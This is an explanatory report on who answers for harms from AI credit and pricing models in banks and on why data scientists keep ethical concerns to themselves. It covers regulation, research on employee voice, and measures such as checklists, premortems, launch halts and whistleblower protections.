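The electrician's bank fits the description. The form's designer didn't know that the model would treat one month's income as typical. The data scientists tested the model on incomes that staff had already checked. The validators examined the model without filling in the form, and the committee relied on the validators. The underwriters saw one file at a time. Each can truthfully say that someone else could have prevented the refusals.

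The SM&CR partly solves this problem by making the person in a particular role accountable for the outcome. The FCA can ask the head of lending for an explanation without first working out whether the designer or the validator contributed more. She also has a reason to look for gaps between other people's jobs, because she is accountable for problems that arise there.

The same problem arises when the regulator considers a penalty. If the head of lending received only reassuring reports and asked sensible questions about each one, she may have taken reasonable steps even though 360 people lost loans. The bank can then be liable while no individual is. That seems fair, because it would be wrong to punish her for something she couldn't reasonably have found. But it means that even with personal accountability, some harms may have no guilty person. In the American system, the question may never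 arise, because the firm pays whether or not anyone can trace the fault.

Even at senior level, a committee can spread responsibility across so many people that no one clearly answers for a decision. If nine people approve a model and the minutes record only "approved", each can later claim to have had doubts. A bank can reduce this risk by having the committee advise while one executive makes the decision and signs a written record of the reasons. The executive might then defer less to experts who know more than she does, so the record should include any objection she overruled.

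### When the system comes from a supplier

When a firm uses a supplier's AI, more people outside the firm influence its decisions. Mills points out that firms and their managers answer for outcomes even when they don't fully control how a model behaves or changes. Lewis Silkin likewise understands the FCA to be saying that a firm can't outsource responsibility to an algorithm or its vendor. On 30 October 2026, four regulators, including the FCA, said that an AI agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the duties of the organisation that deploys it. Guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, updated the same day, applies the same principle to customer-facing agents that a business gets from a supplier.

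A contract can shift some of the cost without changing who answers to the customer. Suppose the small lender that buys its scores wrongly refuses 360 people because of a fault in the supplier's model. Half of them borrow elsewhere and pay £1,760 more each, and the lender agrees to compensate them, for a total of about £317,000. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to £100,000, the lender bears the other £217,000. The lender's customers have no contract with the supplier.

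The UK survey showed that few firms rely on deep technical understanding of the systems they buy. A lender can still test a system without seeing its inner workings. It could send the supplier's model pairs of invented applicant files that differ only in one month's income and see how far the score moves. It could also compare the scores with repayments by its own borrowers to see whether the model works for them. Both tests could give the manager a reason to question the supplier's assurances, though neither reveals why the model behaves as it does.

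The National Law Review reports that some firms in the FCA's examples accepted vendors' assurances without testing or challenging them. Another firm had to redesign a product after a supplier retired the model behind it. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider negotiating a right to notice of changes, and that they plan how to switch providers if they depend on a single AI provider. With two weeks' notice of an update, a lender could rerun its invented files before customers used the new version.

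A large bank can insist on such terms more easily than a small lender, whose business may matter little to the supplier. If the supplier refuses to give notice or permit tests, the small lender may have to limit the system to low-risk uses, pay a person to make the decisions, or buy a different system. This could push small firms towards a few well-known suppliers that already have the paperwork. Regulators could reduce the work for lenders by assessing widely used suppliers directly, though each lender would still have to check that the system suited its own borrowers.

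### When a junior reviewer takes the blame

When many people contribute to a harmful decision, the blame can fall on nobody or on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the second problem in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and those who built it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both accidents gave too much weight to the operators' errors and too little to the systems they had to work with.

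The electrician's underwriter is in a similar position. Her name is on the refusal, but she had a recommendation to decline, a form that hid the problem and perhaps a manager who watched how often she overrode the model. She may deserve some criticism if she ignored transactions that clearly contradicted the stated income. If she had 13 minutes and her screen didn't show those transactions, the people who set her workload and designed the screen had more control over the outcome than she did.

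The SM&CR should reduce this risk, since the regulator can hold the executive accountable, not just the underwriter. But it may also increase the risk. A senior manager who needs to prove they took reasonable steps has a reason to put a person's signature on every decision, because the signatures look like evidence of control. If something goes wrong, the bank can then point to the underwriter's duty of skill and care under the conduct rules. Lewis Silkin reports that the FCA warned against this kind of reliance on review, which can give firms false comfort or become a box-ticking exercise. The US approach doesn't protect the underwriter much either, since a lender that pays a settlement can still blame her internally.

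Before a bank disciplines a reviewer, it should establish what she could see, how long she had, and whether she could have changed the outcome without being penalized. Protections for staff who report poor review conditions also matter, because a reviewer who warned her manager about them beforehand has a better claim that she is not at fault.

Executives can also end up in a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Suppose a supplier changes its model without notice, and the bank refuses loans to hundreds of people before anyone can react. Dismissing the head of lending might satisfy the public while the supplier carries on as before. The reasonable steps test protects her from a regulator, provided she had tried to get notice of changes and had a way to stop the model, but her own board could still dismiss her.

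### Accountability for the process and for one person's case

If signatures prove so little, a firm could focus on the whole process instead of checking every output. Some financial stability officials lean this way. In a speech published on 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall, then about to leave the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that AI agents are a new form of an old problem, since people have long delegated work to others whose aims may differ from theirs. He saw no need for new regulations but stressed governance, transparency and accountability, according to Legal 500. On this view, a manager who delegates to an AI system answers for how she chose it, what limits she set and how she supervised it, much as she would with a team of employees.

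In the FCA's examples, too, a firm that depends on people to catch a model's errors should consider whether to change the model or use it differently, Mondaq reports.

The 360 wrong refusals support this argument. If reviewers had read all 2,400 files and caught 60% of the errors, as in the earlier example, they would have found 216 of the wrong refusals, missed 144 and probably reversed some correct ones. A form that asked for a year's income could have prevented most of the errors at much lower cost. No underwriter could have ordered that change, so having underwriters check each output could not fix the cause.

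But a better form doesn't help the people the bank has already refused. Some may need the money this week, and others may have facts that no general fix would reveal. They need an employee who can reopen the file, look at the tax returns and approve the loan. The law gives some customers a right to such a person, and the Apple Card complaints show how quickly customers can lose trust without one, even when the model passes its tests.

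The two duties can belong to different people. The head of lending can answer for the process that produced 360 wrong refusals, while a complaints officer has the authority to correct each one. The bank has to connect the two roles, because the complaints officer may be the first to see a pattern. If the electrician's successful appeal had been filed as resolved, the analyst would have had no reason to look for the other wrong refusals.

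## Why do data scientists keep ethical concerns to themselves?

The electrician's bank learned about its wrong refusals from an appeal, after it had turned hundreds of people away. Its data scientists had a chance to see the problem much earlier, because they handle the raw data, build versions of the model that the committee never sees, and run the tests that come out badly.

While cleaning the data for a loan model, a data scientist might notice that staff had corrected the stated income of 15% of self-employed applicants but only 2% of salaried applicants. The corrected figures then replace the originals, so people who use the data later can't see how often applicants got their income wrong.

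She might also know about a fairer version that the team dropped. In the earlier example, removing one input made approval rates more equal but slightly raised the default rate. If the team submits only the version with fewer defaults, the committee never gets to choose between the two versions.

An average can also hide a poor test result for a small group. Suppose a car insurer tests a pricing model on 60,000 policies, and 600 of the policyholders have foreign driving licences. The model predicts average claims of £620 for these drivers, but their claims average £500. Averaged over all the policies, this £120 error is only £1.20 per policy, so the overall result looks fine.

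### Six steps from noticing to speaking

*Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2014) defines upward voice as volunteering concerns, suggestions or information about problems to someone higher in the organisation, and silence as withholding them. Its sequel (Morrison, 2022), based on 158 papers, excludes whistleblowing outside the firm and remarks made only to peers from voice. By this definition, a data scientist who complains only to a peer is silent. Failing to notice a problem doesn't count as silence, because there is no concern to withhold.

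Before she speaks, a data scientist has to notice the problem, think it is her job to raise it, have enough proof, expect a response, accept the risk to her pay and career, and know whom to tell. If she gets past each of these six steps 80% of the time, a manager hears about

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

of the problems. Removing one obstacle completely raises this only to 33%. The steps aren't really independent, since someone who expects no response has less reason to look for proof, but the calculation shows how modest obstacles can add up to a lot of silence.

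### Problems that nobody sees as theirs

For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners in many countries, 14% of them data scientists. About 57% said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and 41% said it raised none. Some of the 41% probably work on harmless products, but others may have missed ethical issues in theirs. Only about a third of respondents said it was always clear how their code would affect users, and 37% said their employer rarely or never considered how new features might affect different groups.

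Data scientists can also see a result and find nothing wrong with it. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, found that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public. The team might see a higher price for drivers with foreign licences as ordinary statistical error, while the drivers see it as unfair treatment. Some firms, such as the US lenders that hide applicants' race, also keep relevant data from their developers.

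A data scientist who notices an ethical problem may think it belongs to another team. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. One said colleagues responded to new topics such as algorithmic fairness by asking, "Whose job is this?" Many called the subject taboo where they worked. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and some of them struggled to fit it into their performance reviews.

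Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found something similar in 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics staff, but some treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even when only the product team understood the model. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because fairness issues rarely surfaced. Yet academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

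A checklist can help people notice the problems it lists but make it harder for them to mention others. *Power and Play* (2024) describes earlier work suggesting that checklists and toolkits can make any concern they leave out seem illegitimate. A bank's validation template could have this effect if it covers missing data and default rates but not how applicants fill in the form. In response to the earlier work, the study had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics.

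### Proof and the prospect of a response

The analyst at the car insurer has a reason to hesitate, because claims vary a lot from driver to driver. If the standard deviation of claims is £2,500, the average for 600 drivers has a standard error of about £100, so a gap of £120 could easily be chance. She would need about 1,700 such policies to be reasonably confident that the gap is real. If the 600 policies cover one year, collecting the rest would take almost two more years, during which those drivers might overpay by a total of £72,000 a year.

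Technology firms often demand proof that is even harder to get. A former intern told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw evidence that strong. Product teams also expected fairness fixes to make their models less accurate, though an interviewee who often heard this worry said it did not come true. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer.

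Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that the usual tools of AI ethics give so much weight to numbers that they push aside what people know from experience. The analyst may herself have struggled to insure a car with a foreign licence. That experience is a good reason to look at those 600 policies separately, even though it can't show how large the model's error is.

Even with proof, a data scientist may expect nothing to change. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. Concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the business into question. When an engineer reported an error in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly and corrected it, because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. An employee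 of a payday lender objected to payday lending itself and thought it was pointless to raise the concern. No technical change would have satisfied a contractor who had to build a model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt.

By this standard, the problem with the electrician's income box should be easy to raise, since correcting it helps both the bank and the applicants. The dropped version of the model is harder to raise because it appears to hurt the business.

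### Pay, careers and whom to tell

For *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher also asked the developers what they would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate.

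IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) overstates this result by describing it as most engineers turning a blind eye. One possible answer was to build the feature "without significant objection", which suggests that some of the 74% would object first and then build it. The question was hypothetical, the sample was not representative, and the researchers could only suggest reasons for the answers, such as job pressure or a belief that someone else would do the work anyway.

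Engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues said that money, children, medical conditions and bad references held them back from raising concerns. Immigrants on work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers were more afraid in the current job market because they might not find another job. He said very high pay also leads people to ignore a lot.

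Staff whose job is to raise concerns face risks too. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* reports that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models, and that Microsoft laid off an AI ethics team. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who left a company because he expected to become its whistleblower without any protection.

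Psychological safety is the belief that speaking up won't lead to punishment or humiliation. *Employee Voice and Silence* summarises research that links it more closely to reporting problems than to making suggestions. A bank whose data scientists offer plenty of ideas for improving a model can't assume that they would report its faults. A pleasant office may not be enough to make them speak up. Some engineers told Widder and colleagues that a friendly boss made it harder to raise a concern, and one found it easier when he worked remotely and felt less attached to his manager.

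Data scientists who are willing to risk raising a concern still need someone to tell. Ali and colleagues asked product managers they knew at large technology firms about responsible AI teams, and only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

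People who see no promising way to raise a concern may leave or stop trying. Nechanska, Hughes and Dundon (2018) point out in *Towards an integration of employee voice and silence* that silence can be a form of exit, or of loyalty when people stay and hope that things improve. Some engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues deliberately did poor work on projects they objected to. If data scientists at a bank did the same, the committee would get a worse model and no warning about it.

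### Do these findings apply to banks?

Most of this evidence comes from technology companies or from software workers in many industries. None of the studies surveyed bank data scientists as a group. Unlike most technology companies, banks already have independent validators, a list of models, and supervisors who can ask to see the list and the validators' work. The table shows how this might affect each step.

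| Step | Why it may be easier in a bank | Why it may be harder in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Routine tests cover defaults and, at many US lenders, approval gaps | Developers may not see applicants' race, and refused applicants leave no repayment record |
| Seeing it as one's job | Each model has a named owner | Developers can leave the problem to the validators |
| Having proof | Approval and default rates are ready measures of harm | Managers may expect every concern to come with a number |
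| Expecting a response | A validator's finding can lead to conditions on a model | A committee can keep renewing exceptions |
| Accepting the risk | Senior managers have a personal reason to want warnings | A warning also creates a record of what a manager knew |
| Knowing whom to tell | The model owner and validator are obvious contacts | They may have no power over a concern about the product itself |

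Validators add a check, but they can also make data scientists less likely to report problems. Suppose the data scientists alone would report 80% of serious problems, and validators would find half of the rest. Together they would catch 90%. But if the data scientists rely on the validators and report only 40%, the two groups together catch 70%, less than the data scientists would have caught alone. Nobody has measured whether this happens in banks. It is most likely for facts that only the developers know, such as the dropped version of the model, because validators can't examine what isn't in the file.

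A few cases in the study by Widder and colleagues involve finance, including the payday lender and a respondent who worried about collecting social media profiles for loan decisions. These cases show that technical staff in finance have similar concerns, but there are too few to show how often those staff speak up. The participants also volunteered for the study, and some worked as contractors, who might never meet a client's validators.

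### Fewer people to notice

Data scientists rarely meet applicants, so they partly depend on colleagues who do. An underwriter who reads files all day might mention to the modelling team that self-employed people keep misreading the income box. In an article on Mondaq, lawyers argue that a firm's culture has often worked as an unofficial early warning like this. They quote Mihaela Nistor, chief risk officer of the New York Federal Reserve, who called culture "a backup system for judgement". The lawyers think automation weakens this backup because people feel less ownership of decisions they don't make, can't see into and share with several other departments.

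The number of underwriters also matters. The electrician's bank has seven but would need 42 to read every application. If each underwriter has a 5% chance of spotting the income problem and mentioning it to the data scientists, the chance that at least one does so is 88% with 42 underwriters and 30% with seven.

The article argues for this effect but does not measure it. It cites a 2025 survey in which about 60% of financial services leaders worried that relying too much on AI could hold back employees' critical thinking, but leaders' worries are weak evidence of what their staff notice. A good monitoring report could find the pattern more reliably than a chance conversation. But many UK firms did not report ongoing monitoring in the 2026 survey, so some may be losing informal warnings before they have a formal way to get them.

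### Are they silent or unheard?

Technical staff may not keep their concerns to themselves. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues had to write software that rounded a property's coordinates when checking whether it qualified for insurance. He saw that this could wrongly deny people flood cover and suggested a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client said she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him and threatened to fire him, and he quit.

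The survey by Olson and colleagues gives the best figures on how often people keep concerns to themselves and how often raising them has no effect. Among people who had seen ethical issues in their employer's software, 19% rarely or never told more senior colleagues. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 27% said that sharing their views rarely or never changed the product. Raising concerns without effect therefore seems at least as common as staying silent, though a gap this small could be due to chance. White respondents reported less influence than Black or South Asian respondents, but many of the Black respondents lived in Africa, so this may reflect differences between workplaces as much as between people.

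Other studies probably overstate how often people raise concerns and are ignored. Ali and colleagues mostly interviewed people whose job was to raise concerns, and Widder and colleagues sought out people who already had concerns. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People who are afraid to speak at work may also be afraid to speak to researchers. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that clients did not carry out, but that figure would include auditors with only one such recommendation.

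A bank could tell the two explanations apart by comparing an anonymous survey of its data scientists with its records of the concerns they raised. These invented figures show what it might find over a year.

| | Mostly silent | Mostly unheard |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that staff say they noticed | 40 | 40 |
| Problems they raised with someone who could act | 10 | 32 |
| Problems that led to a change | 8 | 8 |

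A committee that saw only the eight changes couldn't tell these banks apart. The records may also be incomplete. If a data scientist says in a meeting that the incomes look odd and nobody writes it down, she will appear to have stayed silent. And some of the 24 concerns that the second bank rejected may have been mistaken, so someone independent would need to check a sample of them.

People can also keep concerns to themselves because earlier ones were ignored. After raising concerns without success, the engineer who worked on the insurance software became cynical and tried not to get too involved in new jobs, so that he could leave easily if someone asked him to do something unethical. A bank could find out how common this is by following people who raised equally serious concerns and comparing those who got a response with those who didn't. If those who got no response report fewer problems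 the following year than those who did, at least part of the employees' silence probably comes from the bank's failure to respond.

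## What gets concerns raised and acted on?

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses statistical models to trade for its clients. In or before March 2019, employees recognised weaknesses in some models that could hurt clients' returns. One weakness was that people who built models could change some settings after the firm had approved them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm waited until August 2023 to address the weaknesses.

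The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that a developer at Two Sigma secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly made them copy the forecasts of the firm's other models while claiming that their forecasts were unique, and collected millions of dollars in bonuses. Certain clients lost at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. In January 2025 the firm also agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

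On these dates, Two Sigma had about 32 months to remove the weaknesses before anyone allegedly exploited them. The concern should have been easy to act on, since it involved clients' money and had a technical solution. Employees had noticed the problem, but the firm had no written procedure for dealing with it.

Two Sigma also made it harder for people to go to the authorities. Its separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Someone who had filed one would have had to lie or refuse to sign, and refusing could identify her as a whistleblower. The SEC found that the requirement broke its whistleblower protection rule.

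A bank can take many measures to avoid Two Sigma's mistakes, some as informal as a list of questions. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from outside finance.

### Questions at each stage

A data scientist can raise a concern without accusing anyone when answering a routine question. The CFA Institute, a professional association for investment managers, lists such questions in *Why ethical decision frameworks are critical for AI in investment management* (2024). The list covers obtaining data, building the model, and launching and monitoring it, with questions at each stage about data integrity, accuracy, transparency and accountability.

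At the first stage, for example, the team asks whether its dataset is representative. Someone at the electrician's bank might then mention that few past borrowers were self-employed. At the second stage, the team asks whether it is making the model too complex for the sake of accuracy, and after launch it checks whether each input's contribution has changed. A lender would have to replace some questions, such as those about inside information, and add one about how applicants fill in the form. The CFA Institute gives no evidence that teams using the framework make better decisions.

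In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They found that work on fairness was often improvised and driven by a few passionate individuals. Practitioners thought a checklist could give those individuals more influence, but only if it suited the team's usual way of working and had the organisation's support. The study does not report whether using a checklist led to fairer systems.

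Checklists have failed even for simpler tasks. Aircraft manufacturers often designed pilots' checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several items together, and so missed critical actions. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks. Madaio and colleagues think this may be a better model for AI, because teams may not know the risks in advance and often disagree about what is fair. But they found little research on whether the engineers' checklists work.

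The wording of the questions matters too. A team can easily answer yes to "Did you test for bias?", but asking "Which version had the smallest gap in approval rates, and why didn't you choose it?" would reveal that the team had dropped a fairer model. Madaio, Chen and colleagues point out in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that general questions can also be too vague to use.

Even a specific question can miss people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group, a problem that Madaio, Stark and colleagues, in *AI Fairness Checklist*, warn about. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of these four groups:

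| | Men approved | Women approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethnic group | 80 | 60 | 70% |
| Second ethnic group | 60 | 80 | 70% |
| Approval rate | 70% | 70% | |

A team that compared the two ethnic groups and then the two sexes would find no gap in either comparison, even though women in the first ethnic group get far fewer loans than men in that group.

Deadlines are another problem. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) cites earlier research in which organisations treated fairness as optional or dealt with it only when they had time. A bank should therefore get answers to fairness questions before it announces a launch date.

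### Imagining the failure beforehand

A list of questions covers only the problems its writers thought of. To find others, a team can hold a premortem, an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Before launch, the manager asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the model has failed badly. Each person writes down possible reasons for the failure before anyone speaks, and the team then decides which ones to investigate.

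Criticism is the task here, so nobody has to seem disloyal. Writing alone also keeps people from repeating the first idea they hear. Suppose each of five team members has a 30% chance of thinking about irregular incomes. If they work independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If the manager speaks first and three of the others only develop his idea, two people have thought independently, and the chance falls to 51%.

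In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they thought of it as certain. That supports the idea behind a premortem, but more reasons aren't necessarily better ones, and the study didn't involve banks or AI. A premortem can also produce a long list that nobody acts on, so the manager should assign each serious item to someone and set a date for checking it.

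### Recording dissent in the validation report

A validation report usually gives the committee a single conclusion, even if the people who worked on the model disagree. The bank could add a section where any of them can state an objection, the evidence for it and what would change their mind. The model owner could respond to the objection but not edit it, and the committee would have to say whether it accepted the objection. For example, a developer might write that the team had tested a model with more equal approval rates and dropped it before validation.

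Managers may not want such a record. Stubben and Welch (2020) note in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that management may see internal reports as a liability, because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand them. An opponent could demand a signed objection too. But in the UK, a senior manager who considered the objection carefully could use the record to show that she took reasonable steps, so the record is mainly a danger to managers who ignore the objection.

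Junior staff may be afraid to sign an objection, so the bank could let a validator submit it for them. People might also object to every model to protect themselves, and the committee might then stop reading the section. Requiring evidence should discourage blanket objections.

The case for recorded dissent, deadlines, vetoes and ethics panels rests more on reasoning and on failures like Two Sigma's than on experiments.

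### A named recipient and a deadline

A written objection changes little if nobody has to answer it. The bank can send each concern to one named person, who has to reply by a certain date. The reply should be a decision to change the model, a rejection with reasons, or a specific test with a new date; "under review" would not count. If the date passes without a proper reply, the concern should go automatically to someone more senior, so that the person who raised it doesn't have to complain about her boss.

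EU whistleblowing law has similar deadlines. A firm must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. That may be reasonable for a fraud investigation, but it is slow for a model that refuses people every day.

Deadlines work only if the firm has enough people to meet them. Suppose a bank's model risk team receives six concerns a month and can investigate five. After a year, 12 are waiting, and a new one will wait almost two and a half months, even if nobody is trying to delay it. The team may then start to reject concerns just to meet its deadlines. An auditor could check for this by reopening a random sample of rejected concerns.

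The model owner is usually the best person to respond first to a concern, because he knows the model and can often correct the problem in a day. But his reputation may depend on the model, so the person who raised the concern needs a way to appeal to someone who doesn't report to the owner.

### The power to halt a launch

Some concerns can't wait for a reply. Suppose a validator suspects a serious flaw in a new credit model a week before launch. A two-week delay would cost the bank £30,000 in profit. If the flaw is real and the model goes live, compensation and repairs would cost £600,000. Assuming that two weeks is enough to find and correct the flaw, a delay pays when the chance that it is real is greater than

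30,000 / 600,000 = 5%

The validator should therefore halt the launch even if she thinks her concern is probably mistaken. Near this threshold, about 19 out of 20 halts would be unnecessary. If the bank criticised her for each unnecessary halt, she would learn to wait until she was nearly certain, and by then the model would often be live.

A validator who can halt a model's launch could do so too often, because she gets the blame if she lets a bad model through, while the business pays for the delay. One solution is to let her halt a launch for a fixed period, after which an executive must either extend the halt or end it in writing. The validator then can't block a model forever, and an executive who ends the halt has to take responsibility for ignoring her warning.

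A bank may give staff the power to halt a launch without expecting anyone to use it. If nobody has used it in five years, staff may think that doing so would harm their careers. The bank could hold a rehearsal in which a validator halts a minor update and everyone involved follows the procedure. This would at least show whether the power exists in practice.

### An independent ethics panel

A validator can stop a model because it makes bad predictions, but may have no authority to stop one that accurately finds customers who will take on too much debt. An ethics panel, like the one in the FCA's examples, can question whether the bank should build such a model and can hear from people who have no stake in the project.

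But a panel's usefulness depends on which cases it sees. If it meets monthly and can discuss five proposals each time, it covers 60 a year, so a bank that introduces or changes 200 models a year has to leave out 140. If project sponsors decide which ones to submit, the panel will probably miss those most likely to cause an argument. The bank could instead send the panel every model above a certain risk rating and let any employee refer others.

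The panel also relies on the team's summary, which may leave out versions the team rejected. The panel should therefore be able to question developers without their manager in the room.

Executives who appoint a panel's members can replace them with more agreeable ones. Outside members are harder to pressure, though they know less about the bank. If the panel can only advise, the bank should at least require an executive to respond in writing. Otherwise employees may conclude that the panel exists for show and stop bringing it their concerns.

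### How managers behave

Whether people use any of these measures depends partly on how their manager reacted the last time someone did. In a 1999 paper on psychological safety, Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safe taking interpersonal risks did more to learn from their work, for example by discussing errors and asking for feedback, and teams that did this performed better. But the study was correlational, and good results may also make people feel safe.

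Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, tested whether a firm could increase this feeling of safety through a randomised trial with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees at the pharmaceutical firm Sandoz/Novartis. For six weeks in 2021, emails encouraged some managers to meet each team member regularly and talk about what mattered to that person. Similar emails advised other managers to discuss obstacles to the person's work. A control group heard only that the firm was studying meeting habits.

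Some managers received a few emails and a one-page guide advising them to focus on personal needs. Their teams' psychological safety score, which started at an average of about 83 out of 100, rose by 1.8 points (2.2%) more than the control group's. Teams that started in the lowest third gained 4.4 points. Advice to focus on work obstacles had a smaller average effect, which could be due to chance.

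The trial found no clear change in whether people felt safe speaking their minds across the firm. The estimated gain was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way, so the effect could be as large as the one within teams. Even so, a data scientist might feel comfortable telling her manager about a biased input but not telling the committee.

The trial also measured only employees' feelings, not how many problems they reported or how many the firm corrected. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* reports that in earlier research, psychological safety and a person's relationship with their manager were key to whether they felt able to raise ethical concerns. That makes an increase in reports plausible but doesn't show that one happened. A 2025 revision of the paper by Castro and colleagues says the meetings also led employees to see their teams as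 more innovative. That effect was not statistically significant in the 2022 version.

New FCA guidance, in effect since 1 September 2026, gives UK financial firms another reason to train managers. According to Mondaq, a manager may break the conduct rules by failing to take reasonable steps to provide a safe environment for raising concerns. The guidance applies to anyone who acts as a manager, including a project leader with no management title. It also covers managers who should have known about misconduct, but not those who had no authority to act.

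This guidance concerns non-financial misconduct, such as bullying and harassment. It would probably cover a project leader who humiliated an analyst for questioning a model, but it wouldn't cover one who responded politely and did nothing about the model. Other conduct rules might cover that.

### What the firm pays for

Even friendly managers may ignore a concern if dealing with it costs them money. Suppose a model owner will receive a £10,000 bonus for launching on time, and the bank takes £1,000 off his pay for a late reply to a concern. If dealing with the concern would delay the launch, he earns more by leaving it until afterwards.

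*Ethical AI in Finance* (Martirosyan and Fortune, 2025) advises financial firms to reward responsible practice, but offers no evidence on which rewards work. Some could make things worse. If a bank paid staff for each concern they raised, it would get many trivial ones. If it cut managers' bonuses when their teams raised a lot of concerns, it would soon hear about fewer problems, even though the number of problems hadn't fallen. It might be better to base part of a manager's bonus on an auditor's assessment of a sample of the manager's replies to concerns.

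The bank also has to consider what its data scientists can gain by hiding something. The Two Sigma developer allegedly made old forecasts look new because the firm paid him for new ones. A colleague who reported this would have threatened his pay, and perhaps the pay of others who worked on the same models. A bank can reduce this temptation by having validators check any result that increases a developer's bonus.

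### Anonymous channels

An employee who doesn't trust her manager can use a hotline or website that accepts anonymous reports. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to offer one for accounting concerns.

The best evidence on internal reporting systems comes from Stubben and Welch, who analysed nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 US public companies. Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts in them. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of the study. Firms that used the system one standard deviation more, roughly the gap between a typical firm and one in the most active sixth, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

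These figures don't show that more reports prevent lawsuits. Active firms also tended to be older and more profitable, and firms with weaker governance used their systems less, so good management might explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. But firms with more misconduct should have more of both, which would make hotlines look less effective than they are. Since reports and lawsuits moved in opposite directions, at least some firms probably used the reports to solve problems early. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells these systems.

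The results also provide little evidence about AI. About 55% of the reports concerned human resources issues such as harassment, and only 0.7% concerned accounting. Data scientists who worried about a model may have rarely or never used the hotline.

But the study does undermine the idea that a firm with no reports has no problems. Many executive teams told the researchers that their goal was zero reports, according to an article on NAVEX Global's site (2018). A firm can reach that goal by not telling its employees that the reporting system exists. The article cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

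Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small modelling team. If only four people know about a rejected version of a model, their manager can probably guess which of them wrote a report that mentions it. If the reporter leaves out details to protect herself, investigators may not have enough information to investigate. A system that lets them send her questions without learning her name would help.

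Even senior executives may try to find out who reported a concern. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. A bank should therefore send reports about executives to a non-executive director, and keep those executives from learning who made them.

### What the law protects

An employee who raises a concern under her own name needs protection from retaliation. Whether she has it depends on where she works, what she reports and sometimes whom she tells.

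In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to their managers or the authorities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also financially rewards people whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects. But the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that the act's protection for securities whistleblowers covers only those who have reported to the SEC, so someone who tells only her manager must rely on other laws for protection.

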